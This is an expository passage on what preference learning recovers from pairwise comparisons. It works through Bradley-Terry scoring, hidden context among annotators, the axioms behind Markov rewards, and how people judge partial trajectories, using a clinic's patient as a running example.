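The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model for this in 1927, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar one in 1952. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) lists both among the classical models of paired comparison. Thurstone's model, which Mazeika and colleagues used, assumes errors that follow a normal curve, and the Bradley-Terry model assumes Gumbel errors, as in Chen and Liu's method. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two options, the probability of choosing A is

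1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

We can reverse the formula to get the gap between the scores from how often the person chooses A. If that frequency is p, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). The table compares these gaps with those from Thurstone's model, rescaled so that the two models agree at 73%.

| Share choosing A | Bradley-Terry gap | Thurstone gap (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
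| 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 |

Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. With C at 0, the Bradley-Terry scores are 3, 2 and 0. An even gamble between A and C has an expected score of 1.5, so a system that maximises expected score will choose a guaranteed B over the gamble, even though nobody was asked about a gamble.

For an even gamble, the choice depends only on which of the two gaps is larger, so any formula in which a larger gap produces a more lopsided vote gives the same answer. The exact formula matters more for other gambles. If B beats C 99.9% of the time instead, a system using Bradley-Terry will refuse to exchange B for an 85% chance of A and a 15% chance of C, but a system using Thurstone's model will accept. The two models would be hard to tell apart from the answers, since they predict almost the same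 frequencies.

Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so only the gaps between scores matter. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the condition for determining these gaps, which is that a chain of wins must lead from every option to every other. If A wins every comparison it appears in, no chain leads back to A, and the fit keeps improving as A's score rises without limit.

The model makes a prediction the clinic can check. The gaps of 1 and 2 add up to 3, so A should beat C about 95% of the time. But passing this test doesn't show that the scores are utilities. Suppose the patient's utilities for A, B and C are 9, 4 and 0, and her errors depend on the differences between their square roots, because she tells small values apart more easily than large ones. Her answers will fit scores of 3, 2 and 0 perfectly. If those scores were her utilities, she would prefer B to an even gamble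 between A and C. She actually prefers the gamble, which has an expected utility of 4.5, and only a question about a gamble would reveal this.

### Easy comparisons and large stakes

Everyone prefers ten dollars and one cent to ten dollars. If 99% of answers agree and the rest are slips, the Bradley-Terry model gives a gap of 4.6 between the two amounts, more than twice the gap for an 88% majority on a question about surgery. The answers agree because the comparison is easy, so their agreement doesn't measure how much the extra cent is worth.

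*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) proposes a measure of how easy a comparison is. For options with several attributes, the measure is the difference in total value divided by the sum of the absolute differences in value on each attribute. This ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good on every attribute, however small its advantage, and falls as advantages and disadvantages cancel out. The probability of choosing the better option rises with the ratio.

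One of their examples involves three phone plans. Plan P costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte, plan Q costs $32 plus $1.60, and plan R costs $10.95 plus $4.45. For a household that uses 12 gigabytes a month, P saves $11.95 compared with R, and Q saves $13.15. P costs five cents more than R in monthly fees and $12 less for data, so its ratio is 11.95 / (12 + 0.05), or 0.99. Q costs $21.05 more in fees and $34.20 less for data, so its ratio is only 0.24. Suppose the chance of a correct choice rises in a straight line from 50% at a ratio of 0 to 98% at a ratio of 1, one of the shapes Shubatt and Yang's formula allows. The household will then choose P over R 98% of the time but Q over R only 61% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these two comparisons will rank P well above Q, although Q is cheaper.

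The same thing can happen with the clinic's patient. HS is better than HL in one respect and worse in none, and so is LS compared with LL. Suppose she chooses the better option 98% of the time in each of these pairs. Choosing between HL and LS involves a real trade-off, and she chooses HL 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry gaps are then 3.9 between HS and HL, 0.4 between HL and LS, and 3.9 between LS and LL. On a scale from 0 for LL to 1 for HS, this puts HL at 0.52 and LS at 0.48, when her utilities are 0.7 and 0.5. A system using these scores would give up HL for a 60% chance of HS and a 40% chance of LL, and she would object. The clinic could detect the problem by asking her to compare HS with LL directly. The fitted scores imply that she would choose LL less than once in 3,000 questions, so choosing it twice in a hundred would be strong evidence against the model.

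In Shubatt and Yang's experiments, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on a repeated question when the trade-offs were hardest than when they were easiest. They also took longer over the harder questions and felt less sure of their answers. Shubatt and Yang report that neither the options' closeness in value nor differences between people can fully explain these patterns.

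Their theory is also relevant to the probability weighting in the previous section. When people value a gamble by choosing between it and a list of sure amounts, the difficulty of the comparison pulls their valuations towards the middle of the list, so small chances look overvalued and large ones undervalued. Shubatt and Yang reversed the task by asking what chance of a prize was as good as a sure amount, and the apparent weighting reversed too. A clinic that asks for only one kind of valuation could therefore mistake the difficulty of the question for an attitude to risk.

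A large difference in value can also look small when it is hard to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. An annotator who has only a minute to compare two answers may not notice that one of them, though fluent, contains a dangerous error. If the votes split evenly, the Bradley-Terry model assigns the dangerous answer the same value as the sound one.

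Xing writes the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option as

η + β × (the difference in value on full reflection).

Here β measures how strongly the difference in value affects the answer, and η covers habits such as preferring the first option or a familiar format. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, the Bradley-Terry scores are the true values multiplied by β. If β varies, even the ranking can be wrong. Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.0 for A, 1.1 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest because its advantage over C is so easy to see.

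More data of the same kind can't correct this. Xing shows that if η and β can vary freely from pair to pair, every set of true values fits the data. Even if η is zero everywhere, any true values that put the majority's choice first in each pair will fit, with a suitable β for each pair, so the frequencies give no information about how far apart the true values are.

Xing also looked for inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. If each model has one score, the gaps around any loop of comparisons must cancel out, so the gaps from A to B and from B to C must add up to the gap from A to C. Violations of this rule made up 4.2% of the variation in the data, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the rule held and violations arose only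 by chance (p = 0.008). So no set of scores fits exactly, though the best set comes close. The result is sensitive to how ties are handled, since counting them as half a win for each side weakened it to p = 0.06. Xing also notes that pooling different voters and prompts could produce the same pattern without any lapse of attention.

Response times may help to distinguish comparisons between close options from those where the difference is hidden. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single answer gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but the response time gave a little. Unlike the angles in this experiment, the true difference between two chatbot answers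 is unknown, and an annotator who misses a hidden error may also answer quickly.

### What unlimited answers could determine

If the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right, inconsistent answers are surprisingly informative. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much a learner could determine from unlimited comparisons of trajectories in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They assume that every step has a reward and that a trajectory's value is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted. Their "Boltzmann" comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with each value multiplied by a known number β that measures how reliable the answers are.

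| What people compare | What the answers leave open |
|---|---|
| Any pieces of trajectories, with Boltzmann errors (Theorem 3.8) | Rewards of impossible steps |
| Complete trajectories, with Boltzmann errors (Theorem 3.9) | Rewards of unreachable steps, and one kind of shaping |
| Any pieces of trajectories, without errors (Theorem 3.10) | Rewards of impossible steps, the scale, and in some environments all the distances |
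| Gambles over complete trajectories, without errors (Theorem 3.12) | Rewards of unreachable steps, the same kind of shaping, and the scale |

Shaping moves reward from one step to another. Each situation has a bonus, which the system receives when it arrives and loses when it leaves. If every starting situation has the same bonus, shaping changes the values of all complete trajectories by the same amount, so comparing them doesn't reveal the change. Comparing pieces of trajectories does, because the pieces can begin and end in any situation.

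The theorems about complete trajectories show that, under the Boltzmann formula, noisy comparisons determine everything that gambles determine, and also the scale of the rewards if β is known. If β is unknown, doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every frequency the same, so noisy comparisons determine exactly what gambles do.

Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of a patient's preferences. If she makes Boltzmann errors, they become rarer as the gap in value between two options grows, so their frequency shows how strongly she prefers one to the other. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on having unlimited data. For instance, suppose she always knows which option she prefers but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. She will then choose the better option 90% of the time in every comparison, so the frequencies will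 reveal only the order.

If every action has a certain result, a system can pick the best trajectory from a ranking alone, but when results are uncertain, it also needs to know how much better one trajectory is than another. In Skalse and colleagues' analysis, most kinds of data are enough to find the best policy in the environment where people gave them, but error-free comparisons are not, because they give only a ranking.

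*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that a strength of preference can remain very uncertain after a few error-free answers. In its simulated example, Alice cares about the objects she passes on a three-lane road, and the learner must estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The learner received one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories, all consistent with her true rewards. Her true strength of preference was 0.39, but the feedback was compatible with any value from −0.62 to 1.02, so it didn't establish which policy she preferred. Lazzati and Metelli's method reports the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum possible error of 0.82. The usual method picks any reward function that fits the feedback, and its estimate could be wrong by up to 1.64.

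### When the answers come from different people

The inconsistencies so far have come from one person's errors. Developers of language models, however, usually pool answers from many annotators, who may disagree even if none of them makes a mistake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator is, what instructions they received, or how tired they were.

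They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American scheme for low-income students. If the developers train it on everyone's comparisons, it will mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, while the poorer students lose information that could decide whether they can afford college.

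Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited answers and a separate score for each option, Bradley-Terry training ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, changing any one score can't improve the predictions, which is true only if each option's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted share, so the scores must rank the options by their actual shares.

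Suppose the clinic can pay for one improvement and asks its patients to compare three. We also have to suppose that everyone's utilities are on a common scale, because averages would be meaningless otherwise.

| | Saturday opening | Phone advice | New chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for working patients (60%) | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Utility for retired patients (40%) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
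| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Bradley-Terry score | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Saturday opening has the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each alternative. But phone advice gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to new chairs, while 40% of patients prefer new chairs to Saturday opening. The pooled frequencies measure how many people prefer one option to another, but the model uses them to measure how strongly people prefer it. The same problem put Xing's three options in the wrong order, because A won 60% of its comparisons on average and B won 64%.

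The result also depends on which options the clinic includes. Without the new chairs, Saturday opening would beat phone advice 60% to 40% and get the higher score. Halpern and colleagues warn of a similar problem with language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. The number of near-copies in the comparisons can change the scores of the other answers, even if nobody's preferences change.

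People who understand the rule can exploit it. If the working patients pretend to prefer new chairs to phone advice, phone advice will win only 40% of its comparisons and new chairs 50%, so Saturday opening will come first. Here the lie happens to lead to the option with the highest average utility, but other groups could use the same trick to get something worse.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this ranks options by the number of pairwise contests they win. In the clinic, Saturday opening would win both of its contests and come first. But a narrow majority would count as much as a unanimous vote, so the data would no longer contain the frequencies needed to infer strength of preference.

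Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks options by average utility if the hidden differences act like independent random errors with the same distribution for every option. The clinic doesn't meet this condition, because Saturday opening divides the patients far more than phone advice does. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data, because different populations can produce the same frequencies.

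Averages aren't always the right goal, either. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to give less weight to extreme utilities. This harms the students who need the grant, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme views.

They propose learning a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. One version gives each option a normal curve with its own mean and spread, as Mazeika and colleagues did for language models' choices. Developers can take a wide spread as a sign that something outside the model's input is affecting the answers.

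Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a data set in which annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model's input did not include which standard applied. They then used reward models to score pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard model trained on both kinds of judgement scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness. A version that learned a range of scores ranked the harmful answer higher in 32% of cases when they used the average score, but in only 13% when they used a score near the bottom of the range. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%, compared with the standard model's 68%. This shows that the spread of scores contains useful information, but using a low score is a choice to be cautious, and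 it would also count against Saturday opening in the clinic.

### How large the loss can be

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses a ratio called distortion to measure how much utility is lost by learning from comparisons. Distortion is the average utility of the best policy divided by the average utility of the learned policy. A distortion of 2 means that people get half the average utility they could have had.

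A small example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose the clinic is choosing between two reminder systems, and each patient's answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula. One patient in five prefers the first system by a gap of 4 and chooses it 98% of the time. The others prefer the second by a gap of 0.49 and choose the first only 38% of the time. Overall, the votes split evenly, so the model rates the two systems as equal, even though the average gap is 0.4 in favour of the first. The strong preference is eight times as large as the weak one, but it can't shift the votes eight times as far, because no one can choose an option more than 100% of the time.

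If every gap were a tenth as large compared with the errors, one patient in five would choose the first system 60% of the time and the others would choose it 49% of the time. The first system would get 51% of the votes, so the majority would favor the system with the higher average utility. The Bradley-Terry curve is almost straight near 50%, so averaging the percentages there gives nearly the same result as averaging the gaps. Pooled answers therefore reveal average utility best when individuals are very inconsistent.

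Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that makes this precise. It assumes everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and uses a number η (unrelated to Xing's) for how reliably each person chooses the better option. When Bradley-Terry training picks the option with the highest score, the worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². No other rule can avoid the problem entirely, because if each person answers only one question, every rule has a worst-case distortion of at least about η/2 when η is large. These figures describe the least favourable populations, so typical losses may be much smaller. In practice, developers also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, which the theorem does not cover.

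One comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two options from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in a population and how common each type is. The clinic would therefore need to record which answers came from the same patient.

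Another approach is to ask people directly how strong their preferences are. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) points out that some training methods already adjust for strength of preference, but they estimate it with a reward model trained only on which answer people chose. It instead collects people's willingness to pay for the better answer. This adds information that choices alone don't contain, but it brings back the problem of comparing strengths of preference between people. A wealthy patient may offer $50 for a shorter wait that she hardly cares about, while a poorer patient who badly needs it can offer only $5.

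## Splitting the value of a course of events over time

Even if the clinic has learned exactly how strongly its patient prefers each complete course of treatment to every other, it still doesn't know what a single week of treatment is worth to her. A system that manages her treatment has to decide week by week, and such systems usually learn from a separate reward at each step. This approach is called reinforcement learning. The idea behind it is the reward hypothesis, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out what a person's preferences must be like for the hypothesis to be true.

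### When a reward depends on the whole past

Their options are gambles over histories, and in the clinic a history is a sequence of weeks. The four expected-utility axioms already give every history h a utility u(h), and a reward for each step follows immediately. If h·t is the history h followed by the step t, the reward for t is

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

For example, if no treatment has a utility of 0, and a course of treatment has a utility of 2 after one week, 1 after two and 6 after three, the rewards are 2, −1 and 5. They add up to 6, the utility of the whole course.

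This satisfies the reward hypothesis but doesn't help the clinic. The reward for the third week can depend on everything in the first two, so the clinic can calculate it only if it already knows the utility of every course. With five kinds of week, there are more than 244 million different twelve-week courses. Developers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. The four axioms don't guarantee that such a reward exists, however many whole courses the patient compares.

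### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues therefore add an axiom that they call temporal γ-indifference. It gives each step t a discount γ(t), between 0 and 1, which measures how much t weakens preferences about whatever follows it. If the patient prefers course A to course B, she must prefer t·A to t·B by γ(t) times as much. Written as an indifference between gambles, the axiom is

[1/(1 + γ(t))]·(t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]·B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))]·(t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]·A.

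Suppose A is surgery, worth 8 to the patient, and B is a course of tablets, worth 4. Let t be a week of tests. If the tests come first, surgery is worth 7 and the tablets 3. The gap is still 4, so γ(t) is 1 and the axiom compares two even gambles. One gives her either tests and then surgery, or tablets straight away, and is worth (7 + 4)/2 = 5.5. The other gives her either tests and then tablets, or surgery straight away, and is worth (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5. Both offer an even chance of each treatment and an even chance of the tests. They differ only in which treatment the tests delay, and the axiom requires her to be indifferent between them. This is the same test as the one with G1 and G2, but with weeks instead of attributes.

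If the tests instead reduced surgery to 3 and the tablets to 1, the gap would halve and γ(t) would be 1/2. The gambles would then have weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and both would be worth 10/3.

To derive a reward for each step, let B be no treatment at all, with a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t on its own. The axiom then says that u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), once both sides are multiplied by 1 + γ(t). So for any step t and any history h that follows it,

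u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Bowling and colleagues prove that a person's preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy all five axioms. A three-week course is worth r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃. This is a plain sum if every discount is 1, while later weeks count for steadily less if every discount is the same number below 1. If a week's discount is 0, no later week counts.

The clinic now needs only a reward and a discount for each of the five kinds of week, ten numbers in all. It can find both from the values of very short courses. If one week of physiotherapy is worth 4 and two are worth 6, then 6 = 4 + 4γ, so the discount γ is 1/2. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that finds rewards and discounts this way, from single and repeated steps.

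*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) keeps the fifth axiom but drops continuity. Each step then has a list of rewards, and later entries matter only when earlier ones tie. This suits the patient who refuses any risk of LL, since the first entry could record the worst outcome and the second could record everything else.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that writing a goal as a Markov reward forces it to obey all five axioms. They recommend asking whether that is appropriate and considering other ways to describe goals.

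### A patient who judges a course by its worst day

Suppose a patient scores each day out of ten and values a whole course at the score of its worst day. She can satisfy the first four axioms, but she violates the fifth.

Suppose her first day is a 3. She normally prefers a course that never falls below 8 to one that falls to 5, but after a day of 3 she is indifferent, because both courses now have a worst day of 3. That requires the discount for the first day to be 0. But a course that falls to 2 is still better by 1 than a course that falls to 1, which requires a discount of 1, so no single discount fits both comparisons.

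A sum of daily rewards also misrepresents her choices. She is indifferent between days of 2, 9 and 9 and days of 2, 2 and 2, but she much prefers 9, 9 and 9 to either. A plain sum can match her indifference only if a 9 is worth the same as a 2, and then it can't explain her preference. A sum fitted to her answers could only approximate them, for instance by lowering the total for every bad day when only the worst one matters to her.

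### Weaker and stronger conditions

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) had already studied related conditions in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. Memorylessness requires a person's preference between two continuations not to depend on what came before. If the person's preferences also satisfy the four expected-utility axioms, each step can be given a reward and a positive multiplier m(t), which may be greater than 1. Two stronger conditions, additivity and path-obliviousness, restrict the utility further.

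| Condition added to the four axioms | Value of step t followed by h |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(final situation) − φ(starting situation) |

Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom if discounts may exceed 1. Their proof assumes that no discount is 0, since a zero discount would make the patient indifferent between all continuations.

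The multipliers can make one course of events worse than another even when each of its parts is better. Suppose a sedative makes the first week worth 1 instead of 0 but makes everything afterwards count for only a tenth as much. After that week, physiotherapy is worth 10 and rest is worth 9. The sedative followed by physiotherapy is worth 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, while no sedative followed by rest is worth 0 + 9 = 9. Memorylessness permits this, but additivity rules it out because it requires two better parts to make a better whole.

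Under path-obliviousness, only the starting and final situations matter. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that chess and freestyle swimming meet this condition, while in figure skating the whole performance counts. A patient's preferences would meet it if she cared only about how well she recovers, but not if she also minded the pain along the way.

Memorylessness also rules out some changes of mind. Bowling and colleagues mention someone who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but, on day 100, would rather have the $100 at once. If waiting is the only thing that has happened, a memoryless person must keep her original preference.

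### Giving the reward a memory

The clinic can still give the worst-day patient a reward for each day if its system stores her worst score so far. The first day's reward is that day's score. Each later reward is zero unless the new score is lower than the stored one, in which case the reward is the new score minus the stored one. Scores of 6, 3 and 5 produce rewards of 6, −3 and 0, which add up to 3, her worst score. Each reward depends on all the earlier days, but only through their worst score.

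A similar record helps with a patient who wants each injection in the opposite arm from the last. She is otherwise indifferent between her arms, but after an injection in the left arm she prefers the right. This preference violates the fifth axiom, because no discount can turn indifference into a preference. It no longer does so once the system's description of her situation includes the arm used last. Bowling and colleagues analyse a counterexample with the same structure and cite earlier work that resolved it in this way.

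The clinic has to find out which parts of the past to record. It could show the patient two different pasts that lead to the same recorded situation, and ask her to choose between the same two continuations after each. If her preference changes, the record is missing something that matters to her. If it doesn't change, that is evidence only about those two pasts. For example, a patient who judges a course of events by its worst day will choose as if the past didn't matter whenever both continuations contain a day worse than any in either past.

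*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) builds such a record into its axioms. People compare pairs of a past record and a future plan, and every step updates the record. One axiom requires consistency over time. If one plan is at least as good as another in every situation that could come next, judged with the updated record, it must also be at least as good now. The worst-day patient can meet this requirement, although no ordinary daily reward represents her preferences.

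A reward model that scores whole responses avoids the problem within each response, but it returns when a developer adds up scores for successive turns of a conversation. If the third repetition of a warning annoys a user but the first doesn't, separate scores for each turn can't represent that preference.

Memory can't repair every violation. Suppose a patient values a gamble at its average total minus three times the variance. Her first week is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and the clinic then chooses whether her second week is worth 0 or 1. If the clinic always chooses the better week, her total is 1 or 2, which she values at 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If it gives her the worse week after a good one and the better week after a bad one, her total is always 1, which she values at 1. So the clinic's best choice for the second week depends on how the first one went.

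Bowling and colleagues attribute an example like this to the fifth axiom and propose adding the missing history to the description of the situation. Adding the history can reproduce the choice, but it cannot make her values expected utilities, because her preferences also violate independence. She prefers a sure total of 1 to a sure total of 0, yet she values an even chance of either at 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than a sure 0.

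*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) considers preferences over the total reward itself and adapts the fifth axiom to a single fixed discount. Given the other four axioms, the adapted version holds exactly when multiplying every possible total by the discount leaves the person's preferences between gambles unchanged. This is true for someone whose utility is the square root of her total reward, because discounting the totals multiplies all her utilities by a common factor. It is not true for someone who cares only whether the total reaches 10, because a discount of 0.9 reduces a total of 10 to 9, which is below her threshold.

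### Judging a course before it is finished

So far, the patient has compared complete courses. But people often judge only a short piece of behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors did. An unfinished course is an uncertain option, because it could continue in many ways, and nobody tells the person judging it how likely each continuation is.

Suppose the patient compares a month of painkillers (X) with a month of physiotherapy (Y). X is comfortable, earning a reward of 2, but leaves her in a situation worth only 1 from then on. Y is less pleasant, earning 1, but leaves her in a situation worth 5. Researchers have proposed three accounts of how she might answer:

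- Partial return, the usual assumption, is the sum of the rewards during the part she sees.
- Regret is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour from the same starting point. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*.
- Bootstrapped return is the partial return plus the value she expects from the final situation onwards. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) developed this account in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*.

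| | X (painkillers) | Y (physiotherapy) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 2 | 1 | X |
| Bootstrapped return | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 5 = 6 | Y |
| Regret, if both start in a situation worth 6 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6 − 6 = 0 | Y |
| Regret, if X starts in a situation worth 3 and Y in one worth 8 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 8 − 6 = 2 | X |

If her errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, she would choose X 73% of the time when judging by partial return, but only 5% of the time when judging by bootstrapped return. Regret agrees with bootstrapped return when both courses start in the same situation and nothing depends on chance. The two can disagree when the starting points differ, because a course that makes the best of a bad start has low regret.

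The calculations in the table assume that each action's result is certain. When chance is involved, Knox and colleagues measure regret by comparing the expected value of each action with that of the best action available. Buying a lottery ticket that wins may have a high partial return, but the purchase still counts as a mistake if it was a bad bet.

If the patient looks ahead but the clinic assumes partial return, her choice of Y will teach the system that physiotherapy is more pleasant than painkillers. The system might then prescribe physiotherapy to someone it can't help, or continue it after she has recovered. Marklund and Van Roy see signs of this in Christiano and colleagues' results, where the learned rewards seemed to include rewards people expected later. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), named for this mistake, uses bootstrapped return to model the same kind of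 choice.

What the system learns can even depend on which pairs people see. In one of Marklund and Van Roy's examples, an action with a reward of 0 leads to a situation worth 1, and an action with a reward of 0.5 leads to a situation worth −1. Someone who judges by bootstrapped return usually prefers the first action, because its return is 1 and the second's is −0.5. If this pair comes up often enough, a learner that assumes people judge by partial return will rank the two rewards the wrong way round, even if the person's expectations are correct.

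### What unlimited answers can identify

Knox and colleagues showed that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons of fixed-length clips reveal enough to find the best behaviour, even if people make errors in comparing them. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is the best available, so the clips that no other clip beats show which actions are best in each situation. The comparisons don't reveal the exact rewards, but a system doesn't need those to choose the best actions.

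Partial return offers no such guarantee. In one counterexample, a safe action earns 0, while a risky action earns either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11, but worse if it is 9. Someone who judges by partial return and makes no errors ranks the prize above the safe result and the safe result above the loss in both cases, so the clinic can't learn from her answers which action to take. Someone who judges by regret prefers the risky action when the prize is 11, even if she sees it lose.

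Partial return can also fail when courses vary in length. Adding the same number to every week's reward doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, so those comparisons can't determine whether each week of treatment is worth −1 or +1. At −1, the system should finish treatment as soon as it can, while at +1 it should keep the patient in treatment forever. The fifth axiom avoids this ambiguity because it applies to courses of any length, including no treatment at all.

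The last failure occurs when clips contain only one step. Under partial return, we can't learn from such comparisons how much later steps should count, because there are no later steps. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known applications to language models treat each response as a single step.

Marklund and Van Roy are more optimistic about comparisons without gambles or errors, because their method lets people compare trajectories of every length. A long trajectory can replace a gamble. In the prize example, a win followed by a loss is worth 1 if the prize is worth 11 and −1 if it is worth 9, so comparing this sequence with two safe results shows which value is correct. The method works only if value adds up over time, which it does not for the worst-day patient, to whom a win and a loss together are just as bad as the loss alone.

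Their main theorem assumes that some reward represents the person's preferences over complete, endless courses, and that she prefers one unfinished course to another exactly when she prefers what she imagines will follow. Her choices then fit some reward paired with a value for each situation, and the reward in any pair that fits all her choices ranks complete courses as she does. This holds even if her beliefs about the future are wrong.

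Suppose the patient wrongly believes antibiotics will cure her cold, so she prefers a course that ends with a prescription. A clinic that assumes regret, and assumes she knows antibiotics don't work, will conclude that she enjoys taking them. A clinic that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute her choice to the value she expects after the prescription. It can then keep her reward, discard her expectations and plan with its own medical knowledge.

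However, the theorem requires her to believe that where she starts has no permanent effect on how much time she will eventually spend in each situation. A patient doesn't meet this condition if she thinks one course could leave her permanently disabled and another could cure her for good.

Marklund and Van Roy also compare the results when the learner assumes the wrong account. The table shows whether a learner with unlimited answers arrives at a reward that matches the person's preferences. In the middle row, the learner knows how the environment works.

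| How people choose | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Assuming bootstrapped return is the safest choice here because it includes partial return as a special case, in which every final situation has a value of zero, but it gives the learner more to estimate. In a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, the learner needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of short trajectories to reduce the typical error in the rewards to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method recovered the same reward from two simulated people with the same goal, even though one of them wrongly believed that a robot could pass through a wall and emerge on the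 opposite side.

Learning was slower when the final situations had large values. It was faster when both trajectories ended on the same square, because the final values then cancelled out. The clinic could do the same by asking the patient to compare two months that both end in full recovery.

### How people answered

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret on people recruited online. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

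The answers depended on more than the money earned during the clips. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more (a rank correlation of at least 0.3). Regret also predicted answers better than partial return did, with an average prediction loss (lower is better) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% for the actual answers, so regret and partial return both left much unexplained.

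The improvement was more noticeable in what the system learned. With training sets of about 18 to 90 answers, regret led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did. With about 180 or more, both methods always reached that level, though regret nearly always did slightly better. Knox and colleagues had also collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve partial return's results. Without that batch, partial return led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

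This is good evidence that people look ahead when they judge unfinished behaviour, but it is weaker evidence for regret in particular. The main analysis combined the values of the starting and final situations into one measure, so it didn't test whether people gave credit for a difficult start. The experiment also doesn't show that people's own values add up over time, because participants had learned the payoffs in advance and knew their task was to maximise the van's total earnings.

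*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to reduce the mismatch by changing how people answer instead of changing the model, using training and question formats designed to make their answers fit the model the developer has chosen. It notes that partial return is still attractive because it makes rewards simpler to learn. With this approach, the clinic could ask the patient to judge only the month in front of her and ignore what comes next. That could keep her expectations out of her answers, but if she really judges a course by its worst day, training her to add up the days would only hide the mismatch.

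## Learning from comparisons without giving each option a score

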